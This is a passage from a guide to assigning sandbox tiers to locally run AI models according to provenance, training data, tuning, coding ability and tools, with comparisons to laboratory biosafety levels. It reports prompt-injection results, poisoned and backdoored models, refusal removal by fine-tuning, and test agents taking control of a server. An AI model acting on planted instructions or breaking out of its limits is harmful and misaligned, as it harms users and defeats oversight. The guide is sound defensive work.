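| Credentials | Create a separate login for the agent, with few rights and an early expiry date |
| Network | Leave it off, or allow only named domains and monitor the run live |
| Other people's text | Have a model without tools read it first |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Have the agent prepare a draft, and approve each one personally |

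The control on shell access needs to be checked in the harness. OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, is off by default, and while it is off, commands run directly on the host computer. Requiring a person's approval works best for the few actions that can't be undone, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests.

LLNL requires short-lived credentials for tools, so a stolen one soon stops working. OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping passwords out of the prompt and any folder the agent can read.

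OpenClaw's documentation also describes the control for untrusted text. A model with no tools, or only read-only ones, summarises the text, and the main agent sees only the summary. The agent with shell access therefore doesn't read a planted instruction directly, but the summary may repeat it. In Brooker's first experiment, two open-weight models passed on planted content as genuine in about three-quarters of the attacked answers, often while also correctly assessing the danger. It is safer for the first model to fill in a few fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, and for an ordinary program to check them.

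Warning the model also helps a little. When Brooker added a note marking the NOTAM text as untrusted data, successful attacks on four open-weight models fell from 58% to 9% in one test, but only from 38% to 20% in another. Enforcing a rule with an ordinary program is more dependable. Brooker's program calculated the minimum danger level from each notice's coded fields, and planted text could not lower the final rating below that level. A home user can do the same by blocking payments above a set amount in the payment tool itself, instead of asking the model to respect the limit.

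An automatic filter for planted text should warn of possible attacks but never report that a text is safe. Brooker's filter sent the models a message when it found no conflict in a notice. On attacks that the filter had missed, this message reduced the number of attacked notices that Qwen3.8-27B flagged from 23 to 11 out of 40.

Finally, the user should check the harness's log of tool calls as well as the agent's final answer. Most of the 8,648 successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had to leave no sign in the reply, so a user who read only the reply would have missed them. The user can search a long log for outgoing connections, deletions and sent messages in a few minutes.

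## Combining the factors into a tier

The six factors predict different ways harm could happen, and some take much longer to check than others. The times in the last column are rough estimates for one person checking one model.

| Factor | Route to harm it predicts | Best evidence | Known failure | Cost of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Misuse, through stored knowledge | Size explained 91% of the variation in Li's test of obscure facts | Two 35B models took control of a server in 36% and 81% of runs | Seconds |
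| Provenance | Hostile code in the file | HiddenLayer and Düzgün found real malware in public repositories | An authentic file can still hold planted behavior | About ten minutes |
| Training data | Planted behavior, and misuse | Without biology data, O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B models scored near chance on hazardous questions | Even a detailed model card won't reveal 250 poisoned documents | Minutes, if the developer discloses anything |
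| Tuning | Harmful behavior from training, and misuse | Fine-tuning on bad advice led models from 0.5B up to give misaligned answers | Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 | Minutes to read about, an hour or two to test |
| Coding ability | Damage through tools, and misuse | Hacking tests separated the two 35B models, which size could not | With a faulty harness, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% instead of 52.1% | Minutes for published results, hours or days for a test |
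| Tools | Damage through tools | AISI's agents acted on real systems over an open connection without escaping their virtual machine | Agents can often reach more than the user lists | About ten minutes |

The best evidence comes from real incidents for only two of the six factors, provenance and tools, and from experiments and benchmarks for the other four. Nobody seems to have checked all six on the same set of models and then counted what went wrong. A user therefore can't look up how much weight to give each factor, and any procedure for combining them has to work without that information.

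### The procedure

1. Write down the job and fill in the inventory of permissions. LLNL puts this step first because the intended use affects every later decision.
2. Check the provenance, and refuse a file that fails. A file fails if its hash doesn't match the publisher's, if its page calls for an unexplained script, or if an unknown account offers it only in a format that can run code. The user can then look for the original developer's copy.
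3. Assign a provisional tier. A model without tools starts in Tier 1. A model with tools starts in Tier 3, with the network off and nothing but dummy data.
4. For each remaining factor, find the lowest tier that would contain the harm it points to in this job.
5. Take the highest of those tiers, and grant only the permissions that are acceptable on every factor.
6. Relax the provisional limits only on evidence.

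Step 5 treats containment and permissions separately because a higher tier can also grant more permissions. A user who moves an agent up to Tier 3 to run it in a virtual machine can still leave the network off.

A model without tools needs only Tier 1, whatever its ability or training, because a stricter sandbox wouldn't make its text any safer. For a model with tools, these are the tiers that each factor points to:

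| Factor | Tier 2 is enough | At least Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No known specialism in a hazardous field | Heavy training on exploits or similar material | Known to contain planted behavior |
| Tuning | Official release that kept to its limits in a test | Stranger's fine-tune, refusals removed, a broken limit, or no test yet | Deliberately trained to misbehave, as in some research models |
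| Coding ability | Failed a sound set of easy tests | Passed some of them, or no test yet | Strong published hacking results, in a job that involves attacks |
| Tools | Copies of files, with no network or login | A login, real data or a network connection | A test in which the model is supposed to attack or escape |

Three limits on permissions apply at any tier. A stranger's fine-tune with undisclosed training data gets no access to passwords or personal files. A model without refusals gets no untrusted text to read while it has access to anything valuable. A base model gets no tools.

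Undisclosed training data alone doesn't require more than Tier 2, because an agent that encounters a trigger there has no network connection and no real data to damage.

The boundaries in the table are judgments, and nobody has measured where they should lie. They follow the same principle as AISI's advice to use a more secure sandbox for a more capable model or a higher-stakes test. At AISI, technical leads and senior staff decide case by case.

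Good evidence for relaxing a limit includes a published evaluation of the exact model version and the model's failure in about 60 attempts at easy puzzles in a working harness. A low parameter count, a clean malware scan and a high refusal rate are not good enough. Removing a permission is often the quickest way to a lower tier. For example, an email assistant that only needs to sort old messages can work on an exported copy, without a login or a network connection.

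### Why the strictest factor decides

The obvious alternative is a weighted score, in which the user rates each factor, multiplies each rating by a weight and uses the total to set the tier. A good result on one factor could then offset a bad result on another.

Averaging the factors can understate a model's risk. For example, a 27B coding agent that works on a copy of a project might have training data, tuning and tools that each point to Tier 2, but strong hacking results that point to Tier 3. With equal weights, the average is 2.25, which rounds to Tier 2, even though an official release and an ordinary training set don't make the model any worse at breaking out of a container.

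Averaging fails here because one route is enough for harm. If the four routes are independent, and the chances of harm through them are p₁ to p₄, the chance of harm through at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Suppose the chance is 30% through tools and 1% through each of the other three. P is then about 32%, which is much closer to the highest single figure (30%) than to the average (about 8%).

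Attackers could also exploit a weighted score. They can easily copy a detailed model card, and each reassuring entry would lower the score. Under the maximum rule, a good model card can't offset a dangerous permission.

The maximum rule can miss risk that builds up from several moderate sources. If the chance of harm is 10% through each of the four routes, P is about 34%, but the highest single figure is only 10%. Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, describes a method for biology laboratories that partly deals with this problem. It rates a procedure on three measures, and a high rating on any one of them makes the procedure high-risk. The assessor then counts unfavourable circumstances from a list of nine, such as an inexperienced operator or daily repetition, and two or more are a reason to consider a higher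 level. Someone setting a testing tier can similarly consider the next tier up if two or more factors were borderline.

Better data could eventually justify weighting the factors. Cena-Diez wants to replace the simple count with a weighted one, using expert consensus or measurements of exposure. No comparable data on AI incidents exist yet. A company with hundreds of models could still use a rough weighted score to decide which to review first, because a mistake would only delay a review.

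### Whether the rule isolates too much

Taking the strictest result also means that one mistaken judgment can put a model in too high a tier. If a user has an independent 10% chance of rating each of four factors too strictly, the chance of overrating at least one is 34%. An overrated factor changes the tier only if it ends up stricter than all the others, but the errors still tend towards too much isolation.

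Some warning signs are also unreliable. JFrog found that most pickle-scan warnings are false alarms, so a user who refused every flagged file would reject many good models. The same model is usually available in another format, though.

Biologists have made a similar complaint about their own rules. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* reviews infections among laboratory workers and argues against requiring the second-highest level of containment for all infectious work with two kinds of typhus bacteria. It proposes doing lower-risk steps, such as adding small amounts of bacteria to cell cultures, in a safety cabinet at the next level down.

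The procedure avoids much of this problem because it rates each factor for a particular job. A very capable model that only chats goes in Tier 1, so a user who never connects tools will rarely need anything stricter. When one part of a job is risky, the user can isolate only that part. For example, a coding agent could write and test a program in a container with no network, and the user could then upload the result.

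Virtual machines still take time to set up, live monitoring takes attention, and some harmless agents will stay in Tier 3 because nobody has tested them. These drawbacks are usually less serious and easier to reverse than the theft of a password. But the limits stop being worthwhile if they annoy the user so much that the user switches them all off, which is a good reason to relax them promptly when the evidence allows.

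### How biology laboratories set their levels

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, from harmless to deadly. They sort laboratories into four biosafety levels by how strictly they isolate microbes, from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite where staff wear air-supplied suits. The risk of working with a microbe also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are, so a draft of the current edition of WHO's laboratory manual calls it a "misconception" that a microbe from Risk Group 3 always goes to a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory.

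The main US biosafety manual is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The foreword names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle, meaning that a laboratory assesses the particular work it plans to do. The editors explain that no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. The manual is advisory, although some organisations treat it as a set of rules.

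*Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes the manual's risk assessment as a continuing process with six steps. According to training material from the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, the main steps are to evaluate the hazards, choose an initial biosafety level, identify the dangers of the procedure, and then set the final level. The provisional and final testing tiers follow the same order.

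The procedure matters so much because a hazard is not the same as a risk. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) describes a hazard as something that could cause harm, while a risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Its example is a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. A capable model without tools is similar, except that people can still misuse its answers.

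The same microbe can therefore need different levels for different work. Cena-Diez gives the example of HIV, which is in Risk Group 3. Infecting cells with small volumes in a safety cabinet needs Level 2 with some extra precautions, while concentrating large amounts of the virus in a high-speed centrifuge needs Level 3. The method can also raise the level for a harmless microbe, and this case is closer to that of a 3B model with an email login. A common laboratory strain of *E. coli* from Risk Group 1 normally needs only Level 1, but breaking up dense cultures with sound waves in an open vessel sprays droplets into the air, so that step needs Level 2 practices.

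Unlike a strict maximum rule, biosafety practice allows a safe procedure to offset a dangerous microbe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the main US funder of biomedical research, describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent" and allows the level to be lower or higher than the group. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a microbe and a procedure are parts of the same route to harm, as are a model's ability and its tools. In the tiering method above, ability therefore does not count when a model has no tools, and the maximum is taken only after each factor is rated for the planned job.

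The handling of unknowns is similar too. NIH warns that a microbe's absence from the lists for Risk Groups 2 to 4 doesn't automatically put it in Risk Group 1. When researchers combine genetic sequences from several organisms, they have to consider the highest risk group among the sources and initially assume that every sequence works as it did in its original organism. A user could likewise start a merged model at the strictest tier of any model that went into it.

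The comparison is imperfect because risk groups measure hazard much better than parameter count does. They reflect how severe a disease is, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. Sorting models by size is more like sorting microbes by genome length. Even so, ASPR's *Risk Groups*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, calls the risk group the "primary, but not only, consideration" in choosing a level. If laboratories don't rely on risk groups alone, users have even less reason to rely on parameter count alone.

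The parallel also does not prove that the procedure works for AI models. Even in biology, Cena-Diez has tested the eight-step method only on six chosen cases, where its results agreed with existing guidance. It is still unknown whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same work, or the same testing tier to the same model.

### What size is still useful for

Parameter count can serve as a quick screen for the smallest models, since those below about 300 million parameters probably can't write a working program. If an official model of that size has no tools, the user can put it in Tier 1 after the provenance check alone. This saves little work, because every model without tools ends up in Tier 1 anyway, but the user no longer has to consider whether the model has hidden coding ability. The screen doesn't apply to models with tools, since even a tiny model can produce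 text that a harness will run as a command.

Size is also a good guide to stored knowledge. This matters when other people will use an offline model, because a larger model can probably give more obscure facts to someone who wants to misuse it. That risk may justify filtering the answers or logging who asks what, but it doesn't justify a stricter sandbox. Stored knowledge matters much less if the users can search the web.

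Parameter count can still serve as a fallback when nothing else is known. An organisation with a backlog of untested models can test the largest first if it doesn't know their training compute. Someone with a single unknown model can add a restriction if its parameter count is very high. Removing a restriction because the count is low isn't justified, since a small model with an unknown history could have been built for hacking or changed by a stranger.

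### Five cases

The cases below compare the procedure with a typical size-only rule, which puts models under 10B parameters in Tier 1, models from 10B to 70B in Tier 2 and larger ones in Tier 3. A size-only rule doesn't depend on what a model will do, so the comparison assumes that each model gets the tools its job needs and the containment set for its size tier.

**An official 0.5B classifier** sorts customer comments into complaints and praise. The file comes from the developer's account in safetensors format, its hash matches, and it needs no custom code. The model has no tools, so it goes in Tier 1, which is also where the size rule puts it. The tier would change if another program acted on the labels. For example, if a script deleted every message the model labelled as spam, the model would in effect have a tool for deleting email, and a 0.5B model could mislabel messages that should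 be kept.

**A 3B re-upload in pickle format that requires custom code.** An unknown account has copied a well-known model and supplies it only as a pickle file, with instructions to set `trust_remote_code=True`. The file fails the provenance check, so the user refuses it and looks for the original. Under the size rule, which ignores the file's source and format, the user would assign it to Tier 1 and open it. A container with no network would limit the damage, but hostile code could run immediately and would share a kernel with the rest of the machine. If the user finds the developer's own safetensors file and only wants to chat, Tier 1 is correct.

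**A 27B coding model with a shell** belongs in Tier 3, with the network off unless the work needs it. The model is an official release, works on a copy of one project, and stayed within its limits in a test with dummy files, so its training data, tuning and tools call for only Tier 2. Its coding ability raises it to Tier 3, because a model of this size often broke into the server in the Palisade experiment. The size rule gives Tier 2, which is too loose. This is the rule's mildest error, since both tiers can keep the agent offline and the difference is whether it runs in a container or a virtual machine.

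An officially released 120B chat model that answers its owner's questions on an offline machine belongs in Tier 1 because it has no tools. The size rule puts it in Tier 3, which adds a virtual machine for tool calls and live monitoring of the conversation. These precautions do no harm but waste some effort, since the model never makes tool calls and its owner is already reading the conversation.

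**A 7B email-reading model fine-tuned by a stranger.** The file is in safetensors format and its hash matches the one on the stranger's page, but the page doesn't describe the fine-tuning data. Reading live email requires a login and a network connection, which both point to Tier 3, as does the fine-tune. The undisclosed data also rules out any access to passwords or personal files, so the job can't go ahead as planned. The user can test the model in Tier 3 on a made-up mailbox, but should choose an official release for the real one. The size rule would put this model in Tier 1, the weakest containment, even though it reads strangers' messages and can send replies. This is the rule's worst error, because local models of any size are easy to hijack.

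| Case | Size-only rule | Procedure | Error in the size-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 0.5B classifier | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | None |
| 3B re-upload, pickle and custom code | Tier 1 | Refuse the file | Too loose |
| 27B coding model with a shell | Tier 2 | Tier 3, network off | Too loose |
| 120B chat model offline | Tier 3 | Tier 1 | Too strict |
| 7B stranger's fine-tune reading email | Tier 1 | Tier 3, made-up mailbox only | Too loose |

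The size rule is too loose in three of the five cases, too strict in one and right in one. These counts don't estimate how often it fails in general, because the cases deliberately include features that a size rule ignores. The answers counted as correct also come from the procedure, so the comparison can't show that the procedure is right. Someone who only chats with official models under 10B would never notice a difference between the size rule and the procedure.

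All three loose results involve small or medium-sized models that someone has altered or connected to tools, while the strict one involves a large model with no tools. Moving the cutoffs wouldn't fix these errors, because a cutoff low enough to put the 7B email assistant in Tier 3 would also put nearly every offline chat model there.

### A version that takes five minutes

A size cutoff is crude, but it takes only a few seconds to apply. It can protect people better than a more careful rule that they skip, and someone who wants to try a new model may not fill in an inventory of permissions first.

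A full biosafety assessment with the eight-step method takes three to six hours, and Cena-Diez warns that junior staff shouldn't attempt it without a specialist. In comments on NIH's reform of the rules, ABSA International (2026) argued that reporting minimal-risk exposures to the agency is burdensome and may add nothing. NIH leaves unmodified Risk Group 1 microbes out of its draft policy and lets a single committee member approve some other low-risk work, but a laboratory still has to establish that the risk is low.

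The short version of the testing procedure has three questions:

1. Did a developer the user recognises publish this exact file, as safetensors or GGUF, with no custom code to run? If not, don't open it.
2. Will the model have any tools? If not, use Tier 1.
3. If it will have tools, can it do the job with the network off, and without logins or real files? If so, use Tier 3 with those limits. If not, go through the full procedure before granting anything more.

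This should take about five minutes for someone who already has a container and a virtual machine set up, though nobody has timed it. It skips the slow checks of a model's coding ability and tuning, and cautiously assumes that any agent might be capable and careless. The full procedure is then mainly useful for justifying more permissions or a lower tier.

In the five cases, the short version gives the same answer as the full one for the classifier, the pickle file, the coding model and the offline chat model. It is stricter on the stranger's fine-tune, which fails at the first question, but a shortcut should err on the strict side.

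The case for crude rules is that they are short enough to remember, but a short rule doesn't have to be about size. "Anything with tools goes in a virtual machine" is as short as a size cutoff, and it gives the right tier for the classifier, the coding model and the offline chat model. It also gives the email assistant the right containment, but it doesn't keep the assistant away from the login, and it doesn't cover the pickle file at all.

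### When to decide again

A tier applies to one file, in one harness, with one set of permissions. Several kinds of change call for a new decision:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new harness, or a major update to the old one | Fill in the inventory again and repeat the coding tests, since a better harness can make the same model more capable |
| A new permission, such as a login, folder or tool | Rate the tools again before granting it, and look for dangerous combinations with existing permissions |
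| A new adapter, fine-tune, quantization or chat template | Treat the result as a new model and start from the provenance check |
| A new engine version | Install security fixes promptly, then confirm that the network is still off and the model file still read-only |
| A newly published result | Rate the relevant factor again, whether the news is an evaluation, a software flaw or a report of malware |
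| A broken limit or an unexplained action | Stop the run and return the model to the provisional tier |

Tools can need particular care because they don't always run where the model does. LLNL points out that a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software, runs wherever its server is. Connecting a new server can therefore give an agent access to a machine that the user's sandbox doesn't cover. LLNL tells its staff to treat each server as a separate connection with its own permissions and logs.

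Biology laboratories review their decisions for similar reasons. Cena-Diez lists changes to the microbe, procedure, scale, staff or equipment, as well as accidents and new regulatory data. Even without any of these, the next review is due within 12 months. Under NIH's draft policy, an approval lasts up to three years, and researchers need a new review before making any change that could affect the original assessment. Reviewing before the change matters for AI agents too, because an agent can misuse a new permission within seconds of getting it.

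A fixed review date matters less for a model than for a laboratory, because a model file doesn't become more dangerous with age. The software around the file does change, and other people learn more about the model. The user can check for both kinds of change whenever the engine has an update.

Some changes happen without the user choosing them. A harness may update itself, and a script that downloads the latest version of a model may fetch a file that nobody has checked. Turning off automatic updates for the model file prevents the second problem. The user can easily spot other changes by keeping a short note of the date, the file's hash, the engine and harness versions, the permissions and the reason for the tier.
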